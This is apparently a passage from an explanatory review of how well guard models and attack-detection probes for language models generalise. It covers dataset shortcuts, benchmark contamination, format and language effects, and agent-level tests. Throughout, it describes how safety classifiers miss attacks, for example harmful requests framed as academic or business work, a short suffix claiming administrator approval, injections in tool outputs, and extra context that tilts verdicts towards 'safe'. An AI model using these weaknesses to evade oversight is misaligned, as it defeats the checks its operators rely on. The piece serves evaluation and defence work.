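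The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) found that macro F1 fell by 2 to more than 30 points when classifiers were tested on datasets they had not seen. The problem persisted in later datasets. In *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023), a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.645 when trained on one dataset and tested on another, and 0.512, almost chance, when the two datasets were swapped.

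### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies this kind of test to activation probes that detect attacks on language models. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material an agent reads, such as an e-mail). Fomin combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs are the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message.

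In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both training and testing. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher tests on each dataset after training on all the others. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same setup, which left 17 rounds of training and testing.

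With cross-validation, the probe's AUROC was 0.996. With one dataset left out at a time, it was 0.912. The other three backbones gave a similar picture:

| Backbone | Cross-validation AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. A developer could not have detected these gaps with cross-validation, because all four probes scored 0.996 or higher on it, including the two whose scores later fell the most.

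A different probe scores each left-out dataset, since the training data change each round, and the pooled AUROC ranks all these scores together. Some of the gap may therefore come from one probe scoring everything a little higher than another, rather than from worse ranking within any dataset. But Fomin argues that the pooled figure understates the problem, because it includes easy collections of harmless prompts where the probe does well under either test.

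The results for single datasets are easier to interpret. Six of the datasets have an official test set. For each of these, Fomin compared accuracy on the official test set after training on the same source with accuracy when the whole source was left out of training. The two accuracy figures come from different samples of each dataset, and deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts.

| Dataset | Content | Source in training | Source left out |
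|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | jailbreaks, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | ordinary business e-mails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | injections, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | injections, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron e-mails are all harmless, so every error on them is a false positive. The probe's false-positive rate was 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron e-mails and 17.4% when it hadn't. If a company relied on the first figure and installed the probe on its own e-mail, the probe could flag about one harmless message in six.

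Some of the probe's performance did carry over. It lost about one point on safeguard, and it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a left-out set of ordinary instructions. It also caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where the injection arrives in a tool's output. But the same method caught none of the InjecAgent attacks on Qwen-3.5-2B, and 29% or 65% on Llama-3.3-70B, depending on the layer. Successful transfer on one backbone is therefore poor evidence of transfer on another. A larger backbone alone didn't improve overall accuracy much, with the 70-billion-parameter model reaching 83.0% at best, compared with 81.8% for the main probe on an 8-billion-parameter model.

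### Whether the probes recognise the dataset instead of the attack

One likely explanation is that a probe learns to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A probe could score well on these by learning that anything formatted like an Enron e-mail is harmless, without learning what an attack is. This shortcut is like recognising the two prolific authors on Twitter. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text.

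The activations contain the information needed for the shortcut. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the ordinary activations and 96.6% using the output of a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 6% for random guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, here 131,072, with only a few dozen active at once. Researchers use them hoping that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or chemistry.

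To find the features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared the weights from different rounds. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight that a probe gives to feature *j* when it trains on every dataset, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the weight when dataset *i* is missing. The coefficient retention of the feature is the smallest ratio between them:

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ ( *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. If its weight stays near 2.0 whichever dataset is left out, its retention is close to 1. If the weight falls to 0.06 when jayavibhav is left out, its retention is 0.03, however stable the weight is in the other rounds. One feature Fomin examined had a retention of 3% for this reason. A negative retention means the feature switched from counting towards an attack to counting against one, or the reverse.

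Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or lower. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features on each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). Eight of the 14 hardly distinguished attacks from harmless prompts. The other six did, but only because of which datasets were in the mixture, so comparing how often each feature is active in each class would not have revealed them as shortcuts. The share of shortcuts depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

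Low retention doesn't always indicate a shortcut, either. Mosscap, the dataset responsible for the most shortcut features on Llama, supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection. A feature that really represented attempts to obtain a password would probably also lose weight when mosscap was missing, because few examples of that attack would remain.

The abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* on the conference website presents shortcuts as the reason the classifiers fail to generalise. The full paper does not claim this, because AUROC changed by only 0.1 points when Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features. Other features apparently carried the same information.

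The paper's better evidence comes from the ordinary activations. Fomin identified the 16 directions in activation space that best predicted the dataset and removed them before training the probe. The probe's overall leave-one-dataset-out score fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Scores on individual datasets changed erratically, rising 21 points on a set of malicious e-mails and falling 34 on InjecAgent. The probe should have transferred better if the removed directions had carried only irrelevant information, so the overall drop suggests that some of what identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks. That would make it hard to remove the shortcut without weakening attack detection.

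Removing those directions was one of seven remedies that Fomin tried. The others were:

- training the probe so that a rival classifier could not tell the datasets apart (a gain of 0.4 points, with unstable results for individual datasets);
- two ways of giving small datasets more weight (losses of 1.0 and 0.5 points);
- balancing the categories of attack (a loss of 0.8 points);
- balancing harmful and harmless prompts (no meaningful change);
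- setting the shortcut features to zero on Gemma (a gain of 0.7 points).

None of these methods came close to removing the gap. Fomin did not try every setting, so a better version of one might still work, but developers shouldn't expect a standard correction to solve the problem.

### Finished guard models on newly written prompts

A leave-one-dataset-out test requires retraining, so only someone with the training data can run it. A hospital that downloads a finished guard model can't do this, and usually can't find out all the data the model was trained on. Public benchmarks are therefore doubtful test sets, because the developer may have trained the model on them. This problem, called benchmark contamination, can raise a model's score because it has memorised test examples, even if it doesn't generalise well to new ones.

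Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to avoid this problem by writing new prompts. He tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as academic research or corporate business. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by just 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concluded that buyers should judge guard models mainly by how well they generalise, not by their overall accuracy.

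Part of these losses comes from the two sets having different shares of harmful prompts. The new set has 135 harmful prompts and only 10 harmless ones, while the public set appears to have about 800 harmful and 500 harmless. The public split is less certain because the harmless counts in Young's description of the data add up to 610, but the stated total is 510. The accuracies he reports fit 510.

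Detection rates allow a fairer comparison because they don't depend on this mix. Young reports each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts combined, which, with his other totals, is enough to calculate the detection rate on each set to within a few points. The calculation isn't exact because he doesn't say how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Implied detection rate, public | Implied detection rate, new |
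|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching about nine in ten of the public ones but only about a third of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent loss of 26 points is almost entirely due to the different mix of prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 didn't get measurably worse, but it is a questionable model to recommend because it caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

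Young reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 labeled only 12.5% of harmful prompts "safe". Since it labeled about half "unsafe", it gave no usable verdict on the remaining 38% or so. In some of these cases the model began to answer the request instead of classifying it, which Young also observed with a guard model from NVIDIA. An application that blocks prompts when the verdict is missing would stop almost nine in ten harmful prompts, while one that lets them through would stop about half.

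It is harder to say why Qwen3Guard did so much worse on the new prompts. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since Young's margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 points. He suggests contamination, but acknowledges that he can't prove it and that a difference in style could produce the same gap. The prompts do differ in style, because Young designed the new ones to avoid explicit harmful language and chose kinds of framing that he expected to succeed. A test for contamination alone would need new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught those, its problem would be disguised requests, and if it missed them, contamination would be a much better explanation.

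Young's results also suggest that memorisation doesn't fully explain how well guardrails do on public prompts. Across all ten models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but 57% for a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in 2022 and 2023. Both datasets were available to developers, so availability alone evidently doesn't lead to a low error rate.

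Some of the labels are also debatable. In one new prompt labeled harmful, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. The person could be attempting fraud or could be a vendor who needs access. Annotator agreement on Young's new prompts was high, but a guard model that follows a different policy could reasonably classify this one as safe. To that extent, the test measures a change in policy as well as the change in wording.

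Harsh and colleagues also found that a guard model can do well on one public benchmark and much worse on a similar one. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard caught all 103 prompts from HarmBench but only 55% of 154 from StrongREJECT, although both consist of openly harmful requests. Four other guard models caught 99% or more of both. Those four may have generalised well, or their developers may have trained them on similar prompts. We can't tell which from the scores without seeing the training data.

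### From public datasets to one product

How far a probe's accuracy falls on a held-out dataset depends on which datasets remain in training. Fomin's datasets included two collections of plain harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. When only the collection being tested was left out of training, the probe's accuracy averaged 71.1% across the two. When both were left out, it averaged 44.6%. The first test was easier than it looked because the probe had trained on a similar collection. A hospital should ask whether the training data contains anything close to pharmacists' questions. If it doesn't, the accuracy measured without related training data is more relevant, though accuracy on the hospital's own traffic may be higher or lower.

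Average accuracy over many datasets also does not predict accuracy on a new one. In Fomin's 17 rounds on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged about 81% but ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly. On the five datasets of harmless prompts, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.4% to 17.4%. Pharmacists' questions would in effect be an eighteenth dataset, and there is no reason to expect results on them to fall in the middle of these ranges. A developer can use the range of results to reject a guardrail that fails badly on several unfamiliar datasets, or to compare two guardrails if the same datasets were held out from both. To estimate how many of the pharmacists' questions the hospital's filter would block, the developer needs a sample of those questions.

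*LLMs and Finetuning* (2023) describes an earlier hate speech study that reached a similar conclusion. The researchers' method improved performance on six of nine unfamiliar datasets, but they still concluded that strong performance on a dataset requires some training examples from it.

A deployer also can't learn what to fix by comparing results on public datasets, because topic, length, formatting and often policy all differ between them. Researchers can study the effect of policy separately by holding out policies instead of datasets. To learn whether the attached drug reference makes the hospital's filter fail, testers have to keep the question fixed and change only the text around it.

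## Experiments that change only the surrounding text or the type of product

To measure how the attached drug reference affects the hospital's filter, a tester can run the filter on the same questions with and without the reference pages, changing nothing else. If the filter always gives the same verdict for the same text, then the pages caused any change in verdict. Statisticians call this a paired design because each item is compared with itself.

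She et al. call the share of items whose verdict changes the flip rate. Suppose the filter flags 40 of 1,000 harmless questions without the pages and 40 with them, but only 10 questions are in both groups. The false-positive rate is 4% in both runs, so comparing those rates would show no change. But 30 questions gained a flag and 30 lost one, so the flip rate is 6%.

A tester can count flips without labels, but needs labels to decide whether they are improvements. Suppose that every item is harmful, and let *w* be the share of flips for the worse, from "unsafe" to "safe". These flips add misses and the others remove them, so

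change in miss rate = flip rate × *w* − flip rate × (1 − *w*) = flip rate × (2*w* − 1)

If half the flips are for the worse, the miss rate stays the same however high the flip rate is.

### Harmless documents attached to a question

She and colleagues took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks and attached to each the five English Wikipedia passages that best matched its words. They gave the queries, with and without the passages, to five guard models: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two of OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models prompted with Llama Guard's instructions.

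On average, 10.9% of verdicts flipped, and 72% of the flips were for the worse. The flip rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate, and about 90% of its flips were for the worse. By the formula above, the encyclopedia passages made it miss about 19 more of every 100 harmful queries.

To test the guard models on outputs, She and colleagues had eight language models write 54,179 answers using the retrieved passages. Each guard model judged every answer twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages. On average, the verdict flipped for 8.4% of answers, with a range of 5% to 15%. The answers had no safety labels, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand, 30 per guard model, and found that 64% were for the worse. This share ranged from 33% to 80% across guard models, though 30 flips per model is a small sample.

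A guard model that was stable on inputs was not always stable on outputs. The smaller gpt-oss model had the second-lowest flip rate on inputs and the highest on outputs. The ranking of the three Llama Guards also reversed between inputs and outputs. A developer who uses one model to check both therefore has to test it on both.

She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, and the results help to explain the flips on inputs. About 14% of the input verdicts flipped; 33% of these flips introduced a false alarm and the rest removed one. The Wikipedia passages apparently pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the query was harmful. A hospital that tested its filter only on harmless questions might therefore conclude that attaching documents improves it. The experiment used only Wikipedia passages, and a drug reference full of overdose warnings could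 push verdicts the other way.

The flips on outputs don't fit this pattern because they went in both directions. Of the 200 that She and colleagues checked by hand (the 150 above and 50 from harmless queries), 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". Moving the threshold would therefore not undo the flips.

### Which part of the added text matters

One passage was enough to cause many flips, and adding more raised the flip rate only slightly. For the smaller gpt-oss model on outputs, the rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The direction of the flips changed more. For Llama Guard 4 on inputs, new misses made up 55% of flips with one passage and 95% with ten, and the rest were corrections. The flip rate alone therefore understates the harm of adding passages.

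The relevance of the attached passages made less difference than one might expect. When She and colleagues attached random Wikipedia passages instead of relevant ones, the flip rate on inputs fell for three guard models and rose for two. On outputs, it fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five. Searching for passages by meaning instead of by words gave lower flip rates for most models but didn't eliminate flips.

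Some of the effect of the first passage may come from the template around it. The experiment compares the bare query with a template that contains the query, the passages and an instruction for the main model to answer from its own knowledge and the documents. Testing the template without passages would separate the two effects.

Flip rates on outputs also depended on which model wrote the answer. Answers from Google's Gemma-7B produced the lowest flip rate for Llama Guard 2 and 4, but the highest for the smaller gpt-oss model. If the hospital changes its main model, it can't assume that its filter will handle the attached pages as well as before.

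She and colleagues tried two remedies. They let the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer, which reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller one reached its length limit while reasoning in about 20% of cases and gave no verdict. They also rewrote the instructions to tell the guard models to ignore retrieved passages. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five models on inputs and for all five on outputs, but on inputs it raised the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the five.

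For inputs, a developer who controls the application can more simply send the filter the question without the documents. The documents would then need a separate check for prompt injections.

If an attacker chooses the text, a short insertion can worsen detection more than a long one. Ray took 35 harmful instructions and added the same 16-token suffix to each, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. Eleven language models scored both versions for risk. At a fixed threshold, the suffix raised the share of instructions missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the models. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate, for example, rose from 23% to 80%. The changes for the other three models were within the range expected by chance.

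### One guard model at two points in a robot

A developer can also change a guardrail's input by moving the guardrail to another point in the same product. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested this on simulated household robots. A language model, the planner, turns an instruction into a plan for the robot to carry out. The researchers placed the same guard model either before the planner, to check the instruction, or after it, to check the plan. They also ran the guard model with and without the image from the robot's camera.

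The table gives results for Llama Guard 3 Vision, a version of Llama Guard that accepts images, when GPT-4o was the planner. The false-positive rates come from 300 safe tasks. The miss rates are averages over five jailbreak methods, which Wang and colleagues applied to 300 unsafe instructions.

| Input to the guard model | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2.7% | 40.0% |
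| Instruction and image | 1.7% | 54.5% |
| Plan | 21.7% | 44.4% |
| Plan and image | 11.7% | 66.1% |

When the text-only guard model checked plans instead of instructions, its false alarms rose eightfold and its average miss rate didn't improve. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, its false-positive rate rose from 2.7% to 18.4%. The rate for EMBGuard, a guard model built for robots, rose less in the same test, from 18.1% to 26.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. For instance, a plan for making toast might include picking up a knife and switching on an appliance.

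Checking the plan helped against one kind of attack. When the attacker rewrote a harmful instruction in innocent language, Llama Guard missed 67% of the instructions but only 48% of the resulting plans, probably because the plan still had to name the harmful actions. But when an attacking model refined the prompt over ten rounds, the guard model missed 15% of the instructions and 41% of the plans, possibly because the manipulation was more conspicuous in the prompt than in the resulting plan.

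The comparison with and without the image is cleaner because the text stays the same. Adding the image reduced false alarms and increased misses at both points, and EMBGuard's miss rates show the same pattern. As with the Wikipedia passages, harmless extra material seems to make a "safe" verdict more likely for every input. A developer who added a camera image to give the guardrail more evidence would have made it miss more attacks.

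The comparison between instructions and plans is less controlled, because a plan is new text and the planner can make mistakes. Without any guardrail, the GPT-4o robot completed only about 65% of the safe tasks, so a few of the plans may have been flagged correctly.

### Guard models on records of agents at work

Moving a guard model from a chatbot to an agent changes what it has to judge, as well as the format. A chat guard model usually judges the latest message. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, instead uses whole trajectories, records of everything an agent did and every result its tools returned. A trajectory counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe, even if the agent's last message is a polite confirmation.

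The researchers tested guard models on three sets of trajectories. One set, ATBench, has 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories, averaging about nine turns. Because the split is even, readers can calculate the false-positive rates from the published precision and detection rates.

| Model | Detection, R-Judge | Detection, ASSE-Safety | Detection, ATBench | Implied false-positive rate, ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
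| Llama Guard 3 8B | 46% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56% | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 6% | 16% | 11% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 88% | 49% | 88% | 40% |
| ShieldAgent | 99% | 91% | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 74% | 98% | 18% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 98% | 77% | 96% | 10% |

Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard missed most unsafe trajectories and, on ATBench, never flagged a safe one. Qwen3Guard's performance seems to have really dropped, since a version of it caught about nine in ten public harmful prompts in Young's tests. The evidence of a drop is weaker for Llama Guard 3, which caught only about a fifth of those prompts. PolyGuard caught 88% of the unsafe trajectories on ATBench, but it also flagged two fifths of the safe ones.

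GPT-5.2 is a general model, and its results suggest that a model can do this task from written instructions without special training. But its ATBench score is probably too high, because it was one of four models whose votes helped decide the labels. AgentDoG, the guard model that the researchers trained for this task, also has an advantage on ATBench because the test trajectories come from the same synthetic process as its training data, although they use different tools.

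None of these tests is paired, because the trajectories have no chat versions. They show that these chat guard models are poor at detecting unsafe trajectories, but not how much the length and layout of the records contribute. Some of the failures have little to do with content moderation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name, guesses that the user means the colleague, and sends the money. A perfect chat filter could reasonably call every message safe, because nothing in the exchange resembles hate speech or instructions for a weapon.

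### Changes of format and changes of task

Whether a flipped verdict is an error depends on whether the correct verdict stayed the same. A request for help with a poisoning is equally harmful with or without five Wikipedia passages, so if the verdict flips, the format caused it. In the Zhang Wei case, the guardrail has to assess whether the agent had permission to act, which is a different task from deciding whether a message is offensive. A better prompt or an adjusted threshold might fix a format effect, but a new task requires a guardrail built or instructed for it.

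In Ray's example, the task probably matters more than the format. Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in a curated set, with a false-positive rate of 9%. It caught 54% of the attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack AI agents, with a false-positive rate of 10%. Since the false-positive rates are similar, a stricter threshold for flagging can't explain the lower detection rate. The AgentDojo detection rate has a margin of error of about 17 points because it comes from only 35 attacks.

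These items were also bare instructions, without the surrounding tool calls or conversation. An instruction to transfer money may match, word for word, what a legitimate user would write. It is an attack because it came from a web page or e-mail that the agent was reading, and Ray notes that several of the instructions contain no sign of this. No filter could reliably classify those instructions from their text alone.

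Ray then tested the role of the source directly, using 123 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contained the same instruction and proposed action, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. Only the user's instruction authorised the action. Ray measured how often a language model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score, counting ties as half. A model that received only the action would score exactly 50%. With the context included, a model with half a billion parameters still scored 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%.

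A guardrail that never changed its verdict would have a perfect flip rate of zero in She and colleagues' experiment but would fail Ray's. A hospital would therefore need some pairs in which the added context should change the verdict and some in which it shouldn't. It could test long conversations the same way, by placing the same question after two turns and after thirty. It could also keep the question fixed and change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the main model.

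### Training on several formats at once

Guard models trained for one format often do badly on others. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that PolicyGuard-4B, a model trained to detect policy violations, had an F1 of 88% on the benchmark built for that purpose and 7% on ATBench. Pham, Vu and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a guard model on the same cases in five formats.

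Pham and colleagues selected 1,000 cases from public collections of prompts and responses. A language model rewrote each one as a multi-turn conversation, a record of a single agent, and a record of several agents working together. For example, a request to leak protected data might become a tool call halfway through an agent's record. They used these versions to train UniGuard, starting from the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

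The training minimises the sum of three penalties. One is the ordinary penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. Another makes the model represent different versions of a case in similar ways. Let *z*ᵢ be the vector that the model computes for version *i*, scaled to length 1, and let *p* be another version of the same case with the same label. The penalty is

−log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₐ / τ) ]

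where the sum covers the versions in the training batch that the model compares with *i*, including *p*, and τ is a constant. The penalty is small when *z*ᵢ is much closer to *z*ₚ than to the vectors of other cases.

The last penalty applies when the model's confidence in its verdict on one version of a case differs by more than a small tolerance from the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions. The penalty grows with the square of the difference beyond that tolerance, and is heavier when the confidence is too high. If the model is 95% confident about an agent's record but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% in the other formats, training pushes its confidence down.

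Pham and colleagues tested the result on ATBench and on two benchmarks that supply a written policy with each input. The scores are F1, in percent:

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Trained on the five formats, label penalty only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard, all three penalties | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The average gain is 45 points, of which 32 come from ordinary training on the five formats. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit just by training on examples in the new format. On chat, F1 fell by an average of only 0.35 points across eight tests of prompts and responses. On the three new benchmarks, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 43 points to 8.

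UniGuard's ATBench score is harder to interpret. If Pham and colleagues used the test set that *AgentDoG* describes, which is half unsafe, a model that flags everything would have an F1 of 66.7%, slightly higher than UniGuard's. A model that catches 60% of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flags 21% of safe ones would also score about 66%, so F1 alone can't show which of these UniGuard resembles. The two papers also seem to have run the benchmark differently. GPT-5.2 scored 66.5% in UniGuard's tests and 90.7% in AgentDoG's, while the AgentDoG model scored 71.1% in the first and 93.0% in the second.

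ATBench was also not entirely different from UniGuard's training data, which included synthetic agent records in other layouts. Pham and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of input they studied and don't extend it to new tools or new areas of harm.

### Running whole tasks with and without a guardrail

In an agent, a guardrail's correct verdicts are useful only if they improve the outcome of the whole task. Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes in which tool outputs contained prompt injections, first without a guardrail and then with one. The guardrail was a 3-billion-parameter language model that scored each tool call and dropped those it considered risky. It reduced the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it dropped 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In the office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even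 without the guardrail, it dropped 85% of the calls and reduced task completion from 26% to 16%.

Scores on isolated instructions didn't predict well how much a classifier would reduce successful attacks on an agent. Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.81 on AgentDojo's instructions, but when it checked the agent's tool calls in two groups of tasks, none of the three thresholds that Ray tried significantly reduced successful attacks.

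Ray also repeated the 389 episodes from the groups where attacks had worked, and compared each episode with and without a guardrail. In 34 episodes, the attack succeeded only without the 3-billion-parameter guardrail, and in 5 it succeeded only with the guardrail. For a 7-billion-parameter guardrail that blocked fewer calls, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a guardrail to the agent's reaction to blocked calls, but some of them may be due to chance. The agent's behavior varied between runs even without a guardrail, with 45 attacks succeeding in the first run of the same 389 episodes and 38 in the second. Comparing two runs of each episode without a guardrail would show how many differences arise by chance.

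## Tests across languages, dialects and groups of users

A guardrail can work well for most users and badly for some. The hospital's filter might miss more harmful messages in Polish than in English, or block more of the Polish pharmacists' harmless questions. Missed harmful messages are dangerous and easy to overlook, while blocking harmless questions makes the assistant less useful to one group of staff. A test therefore has to report the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately for each group.

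### Why an average can hide a failing group

An overall error rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the test items:

overall rate = Σ (group's share × group's rate)

Suppose the hospital tests its filter on 10,000 harmless questions, 9,500 in English and 500 in Polish. The filter flags 285 of the English questions (3%) and 115 of the Polish ones (23%). The overall false-positive rate is 4% (400 of 10,000), the same as in the chatbot company's own test. From this rate, the hospital could conclude that the filter had kept its tested performance, even though it flags Polish questions almost eight times as often as English ones.

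Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found a gap like this in a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The service caught 1,074 of 1,179 harmful test messages, or 91%. It caught 95% of messages from perpetrators and 90% of those from victims describing ongoing harm, but only 64% of those from third parties reporting harm. Only 107 test messages were third-party reports, so the service could have missed them all and still caught 85% overall. The main test didn't use the service's settings for reports of harm.

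Results for small groups are also less certain. The test set has only 47 harmless messages in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service flagged none of them, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to 7.6%.

### Error rates by language

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested guardrails in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For one part of the benchmark, they took 600 prompts with responses from three English datasets, translated them by machine, and had fluent speakers correct the translations. The table gives the detection and false-positive rates for the prompts. The detection rates are approximate, calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates, which imply that 349 of the 600 prompts are harmful.

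| Guardrail (detection / false positives) | English | Indonesian | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79% / 12% | 73% / 12% | 69% / 11% | 57% / 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70% / 9% | 65% / 10% | 76% / 45% | 65% / 36% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 93% / 34% | 91% / 37% | 70% / 32% | 77% / 51% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 42% / 7% | 31% / 5% | 27% / 6% | 12% / 6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54% / 5% | 40% / 4% | 12% / 1% | 0% / 0% |

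The guardrails fail in different ways. Llama Guard 3 misses more harmful prompts in Burmese than in English but raises no more false alarms. Llama Guard 4 flags almost half of the harmless Tamil prompts, five times its rate in English. Its F1 score is only 6 points lower in Tamil, so a developer who looked only at F1 would not notice the increase in false alarms.

OpenAI's moderation service flagged nothing in Burmese. Lowering its threshold wouldn't have helped, because its scores didn't rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. The area under its precision-recall curve was 58.3%, while random scores would give about 58.2%, the share of harmful prompts in the set. In Thai, the service caught only about 36% of harmful prompts, but the area was 83.1%, so a lower threshold could have caught many more.

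According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), guard models may raise false alarms because they have learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. This doesn't fully explain Llama Guard 4's results, because its false-positive rate was higher in Tagalog (26%), which uses the Latin alphabet, than in Thai (11%), which has its own script.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) also reports a large gap between languages for the successor model. On the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, the model missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi and 4.6% in English. The developers generated some of the training data from failures on this benchmark, so the miss rates could be higher on new conversations.

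Guard models trained on several languages often transfer better. WildGuardTest is an English test set that different teams have translated into Chinese and Japanese. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives English and Chinese results, and Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues (2026), in *WildGuardTestJP*, give Japanese ones. The scores are F1 for prompts, in percent:

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Japanese |
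|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.4 | 70.3 | 67.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 88.1 | 87.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 88.9 | 88.0 | 87.9 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which Kavumba and colleagues classify as English-centric, lost 9 to 12 points in Japanese. The two multilingual models lost 1 point or less. But good results in Japanese don't guarantee good results in other languages. In Tasawong and colleagues' test, PolyGuard-Qwen wrongly flagged half of the harmless Burmese prompts.

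A guardrail's settings can also affect the gap between languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode had an F1 of 92.1% in English and an average of 83.9% across 30 less common languages. In loose mode, which treats "controversial" content as safe, the scores fell to 74.8% and 43.9%. A developer who chose loose mode because it worked acceptably in English would get much worse results in the other languages.

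Performance isn't always worse in languages other than English. In Tuzhykov's tests, the commercial service caught 92.6% of harmful messages written in Ukrainian and 88.6% of those in English. A software company commissioned the study. Language models wrote all the messages, so real ones may be harder to classify. The service caught 94% of the harmful messages that Claude wrote, but only 19 of the 28 (68%) that Qwen wrote for a small control set.

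### What translated tests leave out

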